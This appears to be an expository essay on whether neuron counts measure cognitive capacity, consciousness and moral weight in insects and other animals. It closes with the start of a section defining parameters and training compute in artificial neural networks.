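The two species' scores are not directly comparable, because *Nasonia* trained for an hour and *Trichogramma* for 15 minutes, with different hosts and smells. *Nasonia* remembered the smells for days and *Trichogramma* only for hours, but in other experiments *Trichogramma* remembered for longer after laying eggs in a more rewarding host.

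### Minimums, ceilings and rankings

The *Nasonia* results show that brain size can matter, because the large and small wasps had the same genes and the same training. But extra brain doesn't always help, since memory didn't improve when van der Woude and colleagues bred the wasps for relatively large brains.

Brain size more plausibly sets an upper limit on some abilities. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 5,000 chemical synapses. If each could take any of 32 distinguishable strengths, it would store five bits, and together they would store 25,000 bits. A list of 20,000 English words, at roughly 25 bits a word, takes 500,000 bits. If memories consist of synapse strengths, the worm could not learn an adult's vocabulary however its synapses were rearranged. A brain would need at least 100,000 such synapses to store the list.

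But an animal can learn far less than its synapses could store. By the same calculation, the adult fruit fly's 50 million synapses could store 250 million bits, 500 times as many as the list requires, yet flies learn no words. Having enough synapses makes an ability possible only if the animal's wiring, senses and way of life also suit it.

For this reason, neuron counts do not measure mental capacity across distantly related animals. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 1.2 million brain neurons for a cockroach, roughly 50% more than a honeybee, and 340,000 for a housefly, nearly four times as many as a harvester ant. These counts don't show which animal in either pair can learn more.

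## Whether a small brain can be conscious

A bumblebee that rolls a ball beneath a flower has solved a problem, but it may have felt nothing while doing so. Researchers can't observe an animal's experience directly, so they have to infer it from the animal's behavior or from how its brain works.

### Behaviour without feeling

Nineteenth-century physiologists debated whether a frog could still feel after losing all or part of its brain. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, describe how Eduard Pflüger pulled the paw of a decapitated frog and saw it tuck the paw under its belly and crouch. Headless animals also reacted to fire on the skin much as whole ones did, and Pflüger concluded that they felt pain. Friedrich Goltz later removed only the forebrain. His frogs sat still for long periods and ignored prey even when starving. Goltz concluded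 that a reaction doesn't prove that an animal feels, though an animal that doesn't react probably feels nothing.

He was too confident that an animal that doesn't react feels nothing. A surgical patient who has received a paralysing drug but too little anaesthetic can feel the operation without moving. But he was right that a reaction isn't proof of feeling, since adults under ether still make many reflex movements.

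Learning a rule is far more complicated than pulling back a leg, but that alone doesn't make it better evidence of experience. Vasas and Chittka's four-neuron network can count, presumably without feeling anything. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, writes that no available empirical method can determine whether other species are conscious. Because people can describe their experiences, many investigators first ask what the human brain needs for consciousness, then look for the same thing in insects.

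### A woman with no cerebellum

A person who lacks most of the usual number of neurons can apparently still be conscious. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis*, describe a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80% of a person's neurons. Scans showed no trace of it. She could not stand unaided until she was four, speak intelligibly until she was six or walk until she was seven, and she never ran or jumped. Yu and colleagues found mild mental impairment and moderate problems with movement. But she was married with a daughter, and she had come to hospital reporting that she felt dizzy and nauseous.

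If the rest of her brain had the usual number of neurons, she had about 17 billion instead of 86 billion, so a person can be conscious without four-fifths of the normal count. Other patients provide evidence that a large number of neurons is not enough for consciousness. Widespread damage to the cortex, or to the thalamus, which relays signals to it, can leave someone permanently unconscious even if the cerebellum and its 69 billion neurons survive. The cerebellum could conceivably have experiences that it cannot report, but nothing suggests that it does.

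Cases like this are rare. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) counts only eleven living patients, and *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* describes the data on them as few and inconsistent. The 26-year-old woman tested in the 2018 study lacked a simple kind of motor learning and judged time poorly. The cerebellum therefore contributes to mental capacity, and perhaps to experience, but is not necessary for experience.

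This evidence suggests that wiring matters more to consciousness than the total number of neurons. The cerebellum consists largely of similar circuits side by side, with few connections between them, whereas neurons in the cortex and thalamus exchange signals in both directions. But the evidence doesn't show that a tiny brain would be enough, since seventeen billion neurons is still about 20,000 times as many as a honeybee has.

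### What theories of consciousness imply about size

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi made this difference in wiring central to his integrated information theory. Friedman and Søvik (2019) explain in *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness* that Tononi starts from five axioms about experience and derives a quantity, Φ (phi), that is supposed to measure how conscious a system is. Roughly, Φ is the information that a system as a whole has about its own past and future, beyond what its parts have separately.

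A simplified calculation shows why Φ differs from a count of units. If two on-off units each copy the other's last state, the present state of the pair determines the previous state of both, which is two bits of information. The present state of either unit alone gives no information about that unit's own previous state, so the whole has 2 − 0 = 2 bits more than its parts. If a million units each copy their *own* last state, they give a million bits about the past together, but each gives its own bit separately, so the whole has 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0 bits more than its parts. The current definition of Φ is much more elaborate, but it also gives zero for a collection of unconnected units, however large.

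If integrated information theory is right, a very small system could have a trace of experience, so there is no minimum neuron count. Extra neurons can raise Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, if they are connected in the right way. However, nobody has calculated Φ for a real brain, so the theory cannot yet be used to compare an ant with a person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt the theory, but Giulio Tononi, who proposed it, accepts the consequence.

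According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, planning and speech to use it at once. Dehaene attributes this broadcasting in people mainly to neurons whose long axons link distant parts of the cortex. A brain therefore needs enough neurons for several specialised systems and a network to connect them, but the theory includes no minimum number. Its defenders also disagree about how closely another brain must match the human arrangement to count as having a workspace.

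*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* treats some arthropods as minimally conscious because they are capable of open-ended associative learning, and it predicts that they have something like a workspace. The prediction is based on their learning, so it can't also serve as evidence that they are conscious, but recordings from insect brains could test it. If a bee has a workspace, a stimulus she can use flexibly should produce activity in many parts of her brain, while one that only triggers a reflex should not.

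### Barron and Klein's argument from the midbrain

The best-known argument for insect consciousness avoids the cortex altogether. Andrew Barron, a neuroscientist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, presented it in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). With its assumption about function made explicit, it runs:

1. In vertebrates, structures in the midbrain, a region beneath the cortex, are sufficient for the most basic kind of experience.
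2. They support experience by combining signals from the senses and the body into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings, from the animal's own point of view.
3. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
4. Anything that does this job supports experience, whatever its size or anatomy.
5. Insects therefore have the capacity for experience.

The third premise has the most direct evidence. An insect's central complex, a structure between the mushroom bodies, tracks which way the animal is heading. When the insect turns, its view shifts, and the brain uses a copy of the turn command to cancel out the expected shift. Insects can also hold a heading for a while after losing sight of the landmark they were using.

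Shelley Adamo, a Canadian biologist who studies insect behaviour, accepts this part of the argument, because a bee could hardly forage without a model of her body in its surroundings. She objects to calling such a model consciousness. Engineers can give a robot a similar model without anyone concluding that the robot feels. Barron and Klein could say that the robot's model is too crude, but they would then have to explain what an insect's model adds.

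The first premise comes from the neuroscientist Björn Merker. He relied partly on children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cortex but still respond to some events around them. Key and colleagues reply that such children often retain pieces of cortex, and that the English physiologist Charles Sherrington described responses in children who lacked both cortex and midbrain. They add that removing the superior colliculus, the visual part of the midbrain, only modestly affects visual awareness in rodents and primates, whereas damage to the visual cortex blinds people.

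The effect of removing the colliculus is weaker evidence than it seems, because it suggests only that this structure isn't necessary for visual experience, and Barron and Klein only need the midbrain to be sufficient for some experience. Blindness after damage to the cortex is a better objection. In people with blindsight, the superior colliculus still works and seems to help guide their hands without producing any visual experience. Barron and Klein could answer that people use the cortex to speak, so an experience in the midbrain might go unreported. That is possible, but if people's reports can't count as evidence against midbrain experience, the premise becomes very hard to test.

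Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, acknowledge that they begin by assuming that activity in certain structures is sufficient for consciousness. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who assumed that chromosomes had something to do with heredity before anyone knew how. The comparison is a fair defence of making assumptions, but nobody can yet check an assumption about experience as well as Morgan could check his by breeding flies and counting their offspring.

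Klein and Barron's new theory also gives the mushroom bodies a larger role. A foraging bee must choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators and decide when to go home, and the value of each action depends on her own hunger and her colony's needs. Klein and Barron argue that her brain converts all this information into a common form, from which it can estimate each action's value. In their view, this gives her a view of the world "from here", in which things attract or repel her in particular. Fruit flies, for example, learn about food only when they are hungry.

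This approach rules out some animals because of how their nervous systems work, not because of their size. Friedman and Søvik report that Barron and Klein denied experience to box jellyfish because their nervous systems have no centre, and to nematodes, such as the 302-neuron *Caenorhabditis elegans*, because they seem to respond only to their immediate surroundings. Friedman and Søvik cite later work suggesting that nematodes are more flexible than this.

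Key and colleagues also use function as their test, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a brain feels a stimulus only if some of its circuits predict what its sensory circuits will do next, with several levels of prediction arranged in a hierarchy. They could not find the necessary connections in the fruit fly, and conclude that flies and insects with similar brains feel no pain. Klein and Barron point out that some dragonfly neurons predict where a moving target will be, but this is a prediction about the outside world, not about the brain's sensory circuits. The complete map of the adult fly's brain appeared three years after Key and colleagues' paper, so researchers could now check the connections more thoroughly.

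Key and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that insects lack experience. They argue that nobody has enough evidence to reject it, but they don't claim to have proved it. Because they call their own premises contestable, someone who began with the opposite hypothesis could make the same argument.

### Whether insects have neurons to spare for pain

Adamo has a separate argument that does depend on size. Neurons are heavy and use a lot of energy, which matters especially to an animal that flies. An insect can protect itself from injury, and learn to avoid it, with circuits that produce no feeling. If felt pain requires extra neurons, natural selection would rarely favour it in an insect. An extra 100,000 neurons would add 0.14% to a mouse's total of about 70 million, but about 12% to a honeybee's.

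The weakness in Adamo's argument is that nobody knows how many neurons a feeling takes. Felt pain might simply be what it is like to have certain protective circuits, in which case it would need no extra neurons. Adamo would also need to explain why mice evolved pain if unfeeling circuits would have served them just as well. She can answer that mice have more neurons to spare, but even then an ability needs some benefit to evolve. If feeling helps a mouse weigh an injury against other needs, it might help a bee do the same.

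Evidence that insects weigh harm in this way therefore bears on her argument. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) distinguish pain, an unpleasant experience, from nociception, the unconscious detection and avoidance of harm. Matilda Gibbons and others let bumblebees choose between feeders heated to 55°C and unheated feeders of a different colour. The bees avoided the hot feeders when both kinds held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more as the unheated ones became less sweet. They relied on the colours they had learned, so the choice was not just a reflex to heat.

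In 2022 Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the evidence for several orders of insects. They used eight criteria, which ask whether an animal:

- has nociceptors, the cells that detect harm
- has brain regions that combine information from different sources
- has connections between the two
- responds differently to harm after receiving a painkiller or similar drug
- trades off harm against reward
- tends or guards an injury
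- learns from harm in ways that go beyond simple habituation or sensitisation
- seeks out painkillers when injured

Adult flies and cockroaches met six of these criteria, and adults of the bee, ant and wasp order met four. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* later reported that bees touched on one antenna with a hot probe groomed that antenna more than the other, which brought the order's total to five.

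None of the criteria involves brain size or neuron count. Meeting them does not prove that an animal feels pain, since each could in principle be met without feeling. For example, *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which gabapentin, a drug doctors use for nerve pain, altered cockroaches' responses to heat. The drug might have done so by quietening the nerves that detect heat, whether or not the cockroaches felt anything.

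The scores also depend on how much researchers have studied each group, so a low score may mean that nobody has looked for the signs. Fruit flies are standard laboratory animals, so researchers are more likely to have looked for each sign in them than in beetles. In *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, Elwood (2023) finds evidence consistent with pain in crustaceans, insects and, to a lesser extent, spiders, but notes that other arthropods have received little attention.

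The two approaches diverge widely on the fruit fly. It meets six of the eight criteria that Gibbons and colleagues used, yet Key and colleagues conclude from its wiring that it cannot feel pain. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* narrows the gap slightly by arguing that insects' brains can turn responses to harm up or down, as ours can, which makes it less plausible that the responses are fixed reflexes. But a brain could adjust them unconsciously, and the paper leaves open whether this control is related to pain.

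### Size in current frameworks

Scientists and philosophers who advise on animal welfare increasingly try to avoid choosing one theory of consciousness. *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It holds that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animals. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) infers that researchers may have overestimated the neural complexity that consciousness requires. That would be true only if insects are conscious, which the declaration leaves open despite the article's headline.

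The philosopher Jonathan Birch set out Barron and Klein's reasoning in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* and develops a similar approach in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence establishes a realistic possibility of sentience and is detailed enough to identify risks to its welfare. Insects qualify, and a small brain doesn't rule them out, because some theories Birch considers reasonable would allow an animal with one to be sentient. He treats organoids, small clumps of human neural tissue grown in laboratories, in much the same way. An organoid that developed a working brainstem, with cycles of sleep and waking, would become a candidate regardless of how many cells it had.

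Birch's approach is sensible for deciding when to take precautions, but a realistic possibility could be anything from quite unlikely to nearly certain. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, try to strengthen the evidence with work on emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and how insects tell themselves from other things. For example, fruit flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol, even though it shortens their lives. This looks much like human behaviour, but flies and people might share some of the chemistry of reward without sharing the feeling. Chittka and colleagues accept that insect consciousness is still not formally certain.

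### The neurons of an ant colony

An ant colony is a good test of whether a total neuron count means anything by itself. A harvester ant has about 90,000 brain cells, so 10,000 ants have 900 million, about a thousand times as many as a honeybee. Some ant species have colonies of more than a million, and a million ants with brains like a harvester ant's would have 90 billion brain cells, slightly more than the number of neurons in a human brain.

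If each ant in a colony were put in a separate jar, the total number of neurons would stay the same, but hardly anyone would think the jars contained one large mind. If the colony has a mind of its own, it must be because of how the ants affect one another. A human mind also depends on how its neurons affect one another, since 86 billion neurons in separate dishes would not be a person.

Friedman and Søvik propose using real insect colonies to test theories of consciousness. If a theory implies that a colony is conscious, they challenge its supporters either to accept that conclusion or to explain what the colony lacks. They take no position on whether colonies are conscious. Theories that require particular parts of a brain exclude colonies from the start, so the test is more useful for theories that define consciousness by function.

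It produces an awkward result when applied to Barron and Klein's account. A colony exploits the food around it efficiently, and experiments suggest that its foraging trails are subject to some spatial illusions. No ant has the whole plan, so Barron and Klein could say that a colony has no centre where information comes together. Friedman and Søvik ask what counts as a centre, given that no single neuron has the whole plan either. The 2025 version of the theory suggests an answer. A bee's brain has to choose one action for one body, whereas a colony can forage, remove rubbish and defend its nest at the same time, so it may not need a single point of view.

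Friedman and Søvik also suggest a test of mood. Honeybees that have learned that one smell means sugar and another means something bitter become less willing to try a mixture of the two after being shaken vigorously. Some researchers interpret this as pessimism. Friedman and Søvik ask why an ant colony shouldn't also be called pessimistic if, after being shaken, it foraged less in response to an ambiguous signal. But the colony might forage less because its ants were individually pessimistic. Experimenters could check this by shaking and testing ants one at a time. If single ants showed the bias, a colony-level mood wouldn't be needed to explain the colony's behavior.

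Under integrated information theory, when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, so an ant and its colony cannot both be conscious. Friedman and Søvik think the colony would probably have the higher Φ, because it integrates more information than the same workers would if they were separated. But separated workers, taken as one system, have a Φ of zero, like the million units that copy only themselves, so this comparison shows only that the colony's Φ is above zero. To be conscious, the colony would need a higher Φ than a single ant's brain, whose densely connected neurons signal within milliseconds. Ants pass on information much more slowly, by touch and scent. The ant therefore seems more likely to have the higher Φ, although nobody has calculated either value.

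Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, rejects the idea that one conscious being cannot contain others. He argues only that consciousness in ants would not rule out consciousness in their colony, or the reverse, and not that either is conscious. If he is right and both are conscious, adding the colony's neurons to those of its ants would count the same cells twice.

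## Neuron counts as moral weights

If chickens and ants can feel, anyone who wants to reduce suffering has to decide how much the animals' welfare counts relative to people's. Several philosophers and economists have suggested using neuron counts as rough weights. A chicken has about 1/390 as many neurons as a person, so a given improvement in a chicken's welfare would count 1/390 as much as the same improvement in a person's.

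### Who proposed it

Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals*, wanted to bring animals into cost-benefit analysis, which normally counts only human gains and losses. They compare neuron counts to consumption, which economists use as an imperfect measure of people's well-being. In another chapter, *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, they attribute the neglect of animals partly to prejudice and partly to a lack of good methods.

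The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a wider public in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he calls it a very rough heuristic. He reasons that pain results from activity in certain neurons, so it shouldn't matter more when those neurons are divided among 400 chickens than when they are all in one person. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports that, by his totals, people have 30 times as many neurons as all farmed animals combined, but wild fish have 17 times as many as people. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), a supplement on the book's website by the researcher who compiled the counts, describes them as a plausible but imperfect proxy and the numbers as very uncertain.

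In *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander compared how much moral value his readers gave each animal with its number of neurons in the cortex, or the cortex's counterpart in birds. An elephant would count as much as three people by total neurons, but only a third as much as one person by cortical neurons. Alexander later marked the post as partially retracted and wrote that he was no longer confident in it.

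Alexander also applied the counts to diet. A cow yields about 405,000 calories and a chicken about 3,000, so replacing one cow takes 135 chickens. By his figures, a cow has six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken. Eating beef therefore does less harm, measured in weighted deaths, unless a cow counts for more than 135 chickens. Squaring the neuron ratio gives only 36, so even a large error in the weights would not change the answer. But the calculation leaves out cattle's effect on the climate and how long and how badly each animal lives.

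### Ten people and 5,000 chickens

Other comparisons are much closer. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Adam Shriver imagines a choice between two projects. One raises the welfare of ten people by two points each on a ten-point scale. The other raises the welfare of 5,000 chickens by two points each. Shriver gives a chicken a weight of 1/390, or 0.002564:

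- People: 10 × 2 = 20
- Chickens: 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.64

Shriver's report gives 12.82 for the chickens, apparently because he left out the factor of 2, and he concludes that helping the people is better. The correct figure reverses that conclusion. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, any project that helps more than 3,900 chickens this much does more good than helping the ten people.

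The example also assumes that moral weight is proportional to neuron count, but Shriver notes that other relationships are possible. A more general formula gives an animal with *n* neurons a weight of (*n*/*N*)^*a*, where *N* is a person's neuron count and the exponent *a* sets how steeply weight rises with neurons. The table uses a harvester ant with 90,000 brain cells, about 1/956,000 of a person's neuron count. The gain for the ten people is 20 in every row.

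| Exponent *a* | Gain for 5,000 chickens | Gain for 5,000 ants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every animal equal) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 (square root) | 506 | 10.2 |
| 1 (proportional) | 25.6 | 0.01 |
| 2 (square) | 0.07 | 0.00000001 |

The chickens have the greater total moral weight for any exponent below about 1.04. Matching the ten people takes 9.6 million ants with proportional weights, but fewer than 10,000 with square-root weights. Nobody has measured the exponent, and it is not clear what measurement would reveal it. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, describes equal weights as the standard view among animal-rights philosophers.

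The exponent also determines whether dividing neurons among more animals changes their total weight. If *k* animals together have as many neurons as one person, each weighs (1/*k*)^*a*, and together they weigh *k* × (1/*k*)^*a* = *k*^(1−*a*). The total is one person when *a* is 1, as MacAskill's reasoning requires. When *a* is 1/2, the total is √*k*, so a million such animals would count as much as a thousand people.

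eukaryote (2019), in *Small animals have enormous brains for their size*, writes that 300,000 ants, weighing about two pounds, have as many neurons as a person, although it would take about a million harvester ants. In a comment on the essay, Michael St. Jules applies square-root weights to the 1.5 to 2.5 million mites that live on a typical human body. He assumes that a mite has at least the 302 neurons of a roundworm, and finds that the mites would outweigh their host by at least 80 to 1. With proportional weights, the same mites would count for about 1% of a person or less.

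### Why more neurons might mean more moral weight

Neuron counts are convenient because they are measurable, but that is no reason to think they track moral weight. Shriver found few explicit arguments that they do, so he put together the most plausible ones himself.

One argument for using neuron counts as moral weights is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and more intelligent animals tend to matter more. But two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. If each were 0.7, the correlation between neuron count and moral weight could be anything from about −0.02 to 1. Shriver also doubts that intelligence adds moral weight, since few people think a child's pain matters less than an adult's. Intelligence can even make pain easier to bear, as when a patient knows the pain will soon end. A defender could reply that intelligence also allows new kinds of suffering,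 such as months of dread before an operation. That is a good reason to care whether an animal can anticipate harm, but experimenters can test for this without counting neurons.

Another argument for neuron counts is that some mental capacities require a minimum number of neurons. Shriver accepts that feeling pain probably requires some representation of the body, some way of registering intensity and some influence on behaviour, all of which take neurons. An animal with more neurons might meet more of these requirements. He objects that if the capacities are what matter, researchers should look for them directly, especially since bees have several that people once thought required large brains. This is convincing for bees, which scientists have studied for decades, but a neuron count might still be better than no evidence for a species that nobody has tested.

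A large brain might also contain many conscious subsystems, each with experiences unknown to the whole person. Even people who find this unlikely might give the possibility great importance because so much would be at stake. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a person and a chicken matter equally, and a 1% chance that the person matters 390 times as much because of extra subsystems. The person's expected moral weight is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 390 = 4.89 times the chicken's.

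But the result depends on the unit. If the person's weight is fixed at 1, the chicken's expected weight is 0.99 + 0.01/390, or about 0.99, so the person counts for only 1.01 chickens. A supporter could argue that a single subsystem is the natural unit, because its value is the same whichever hypothesis is true. Shriver's own objections are that other unlikely hypotheses may favour small animals just as strongly, and that scientists usually rely on people's reports to tell conscious states from unconscious ones. The supporter can answer, as Barron and Klein could about the midbrain, that some experiences may go unreported. That possibility is not evidence that such experiences exist. In comments on his report, Shriver adds that neither MacAskill nor Budolfson and Spears explicitly assume hidden experiences.

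The most direct argument for using neuron counts as moral weights is that extra neurons make experience stronger. Shriver finds little support for this in brain scans. Some studies link greater pain sensitivity to a thicker cortex in certain areas, but people with chronic pain often have less tissue in areas associated with pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues identified acute physical pain with more than 90% accuracy from patterns of brain activity, which included decreases in some areas. These results are weaker evidence about species than about people, because two people's neuron counts differ far less than a person's and a chicken's.

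Shriver also imagines replacing one direct connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always triggers the next. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input as before, so it is hard to believe that it could suffer 62.5% more. A defender of neuron counts can reply that real brains prune neurons that do nothing useful, so an animal's extra neurons usually have some effect.

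That effect may or may not be stronger feeling. Shriver describes two possibilities from unpublished work by the philosopher Henry Shevlin. If one animal can distinguish ten levels of pain and another a hundred, the second animal's levels might be finer divisions of the same range, as when a ruler shows millimetres instead of centimetres. Or they might be steps of the same size, in which case its worst pain is far worse. Only the second possibility would give the animal a greater capacity to suffer, and Shriver knows of no reason to prefer it.

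### Neuron counts as one input among several

Shriver still sees some use for neuron counts. Most economic analysis gives animals no weight, and he argues that a small positive weight is probably closer to the truth. For a single animal that can feel, a weight based on neuron count is closer than zero unless it is more than double the true weight. But if an animal can't feel, any positive weight is too high, and the error could become very large when multiplied across trillions of insects. Shriver recommends combining neuron counts with evidence about particular capacities, and giving some credence to the view that all animals' suffering counts equally.

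Even this modest use requires reasonably accurate counts, and none exist for farmed fish. Estimates have relied on counts from guppies, zebrafish and cleaner fish, which weigh from less than half a gram to a few grams. One public calculator listed 10 million neurons for a three-kilogram salmon, the same count as for a zebrafish, which is about 4,000 times lighter. Another estimate for salmon ranged from 8 to 64 million. A formula relating neurons to body weight in other animals gives 1.9 billion, or about 130 million after correcting for fish's small brains.

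MacAskill's total for farmed animals is sensitive to the number of neurons in a fish, which is uncertain. He assumed 20 million, and there are about 100 billion farmed fish. If each had 130 million neurons instead, people would outweigh farmed animals by about 20 to 1 rather than 30 to 1. If each had 1.9 billion, the ratio would be about 3 to 1.

### Scoring capacities instead

The philosopher Bob Fischer led the Rethink Priorities project that included Shriver's report, and set out the project's main alternative to neuron counts in *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). The project estimates each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst an individual can feel at one time. Its researchers looked for evidence of dozens of traits that might affect this range, such as anxiety and social behaviour. They used several models to convert the evidence into scores, combined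 the results, and lowered them for species that might not be sentient.

By these estimates, a chicken's welfare range is about a third of a person's. Replacing 1/390 with 1/3 in Shriver's example raises the chickens' gain from 25.64 to more than 3,300. One commentator found that neuron counts raised to a power of about 0.19 reproduce the book's estimates fairly well. Animals with more neurons may have more of the traits on the list, so this match isn't independent support for counting neurons.

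Critics object that the model with the most influence on the results just adds up traits. As with the criteria for pain in insects, a low score may only mean that few people have studied the species. The model also treats traits as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo both count as social, although a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. The score also depends on which traits are on the list. If a person has all 48 traits and a bee has 12, the bee scores a quarter. Adding 48 traits found only in people would halve the bee's score, even though the evidence about bees would be the same.

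The project's researchers accept these limitations, several of which they pointed out themselves. Their method has the advantage that new experiments can improve it. If someone shows that shrimp play, the shrimp's score goes up for a reason that bears on their welfare, whereas a more accurate neuron count would leave open whether the extra neurons are involved in feeling. But researchers have no independent measure of welfare against which to check either method's weights, and by 2026 they still had not agreed on a set of weights.

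### Bostrom's duplicated brain

MacAskill's reasoning assumes that it makes no difference how neurons are divided among minds. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a related question, whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He thinks there are two. If there were only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world.

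Bostrom also argues that in an infinite universe every possible state of a human brain would almost certainly exist somewhere. If identical states shared one experience, nobody could cause new pain. But an infinite universe would contain infinite pain on Bostrom's view too, and one more experience would not increase the total, which weakens this argument. He can still say that the torturer has created an experience that would not otherwise have existed.

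To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He imagines splitting its every wire and component lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. Until the insulation is added, current can flow around a blockage in one half by passing through the other, so the halves still work as one machine. The insulation lets each half compute independently, and there are then two minds.

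If an engineer replaces each component of a computer with a pair and joins their outputs before they reach the next pair, the computer has twice as many components but still runs one computation. Bostrom concludes that it has one experience. If brains are similar, a brain with two neurons doing the job of one would not feel twice as much, contrary to weighting in proportion to neuron count. Neurons divided among 400 chickens, by contrast, form 400 separate systems, each of which might have a complete experience of its own.

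Bostrom also thinks the amount of experience can be a fraction. A computer built from unreliable parts might run the program correctly by luck. He finds it arbitrary to choose an exact level of reliability at which experience begins, so he suggests such a machine might have, say, 0.85 of an experience. This would feel the same as a whole one. One could instead say there is no fact about whether the machine is running the program.

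Bostrom's argument doesn't support the claim that a chicken likewise has 1/390 of a human experience. He notes that animals differ in what their experiences are like, and that it is not obvious they differ in quantity of experience in his sense. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* still treats as an open question how degrees of consciousness, if they exist, would affect the value of a pain.

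### Sebo's rebugnant conclusion

However small an insect's moral weight is, enough insects can outweigh any number of people. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) explores what this means for classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total pleasure minus pain. Sebo adapts an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seem better off as a population than one million with a million units each. Repeating this step eventually leads to an enormous population whose members have one unit each. Parfit called it repugnant to prefer that population to the first, even though it has more pleasure in total.

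Sebo replaces the barely happy people with insects. With proportional neuron weights, a quadrillion contented harvester ants contain slightly more welfare than a billion equally contented people. With square-root weights, a trillion ants are enough. Sebo assumes only that animals with larger brains tend to have more capacity for welfare, and doubts that this capacity is a simple function of neuron count. The weights affect how many ants are needed, but only a weight of zero avoids the conclusion.

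Counting neurons protects human interests only when the comparison leaves out small wild animals. Sebo cites an informal estimate of 10²³ to 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. Eight billion people have about 7 × 10²⁰, less than 1% of the total.

Sebo's "Pascal's bugging" adds uncertainty about whether the animals feel anything. A utilitarian who follows standard decision theory multiplies the number of animals by the probability that they are sentient and by the moral weight each would have if sentient. If weight is proportional to neuron count, a nematode with 300 neurons has about 3.5 billionths of the weight of a person. With a 1% chance of sentience, 10²⁰ nematodes would have the same expected weight as 3.5 billion people. With a chance of one in 100 million, they would have the same expected weight as 3,500 people. So a tiny probability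 of sentience is not enough by itself to give nematodes priority, but nobody knows how to choose between these two probabilities.

A critic can avoid these conclusions by denying that pleasure is all that matters, that totals determine which world is better, or that we must always produce the best outcome. To avoid Pascal's bugging, one can also ignore extremely small probabilities. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusions in theory but would probably not have to put insects first any time soon, because people know little about how to improve insects' lives and human decisions will affect animals far into the future. It is also unclear whether most insects have good lives, since many species produce huge numbers of young that soon die. If their lives are mostly bad, the same arithmetic would favour fewer insects.

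The dispute has since widened to other ethical views. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, argue that certain ethical principles, combined with recent work on animals and computers, would give humanity a drastically lower priority. They acknowledge that critics may find this absurd enough to reject the principles. Sebo replies to such reactions that people would find the conclusion absurd even if it were true, because they are self-interested and grasp large numbers poorly. This reply weakens the intuition as evidence against utilitarianism, but it is not evidence that an ant's welfare adds up as the theory requires.

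## Parameter and compute counts in artificial systems

Engineers know exactly how many parameters an artificial neural network has, whereas two careful counts of a fruit fly's neurons can differ by a factor of two. They can also record how much computation was used to train the network, although companies often keep both figures secret. Artificial networks offer a cleaner test of size as a measure of capacity than animals do, because engineers can change a network's size while holding everything else fixed.

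### What parameters and training compute count

A parameter is a number in a model that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights, which the network's units multiply by their inputs before adding up the results. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

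Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary language model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, it is roughly 6*ND*. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

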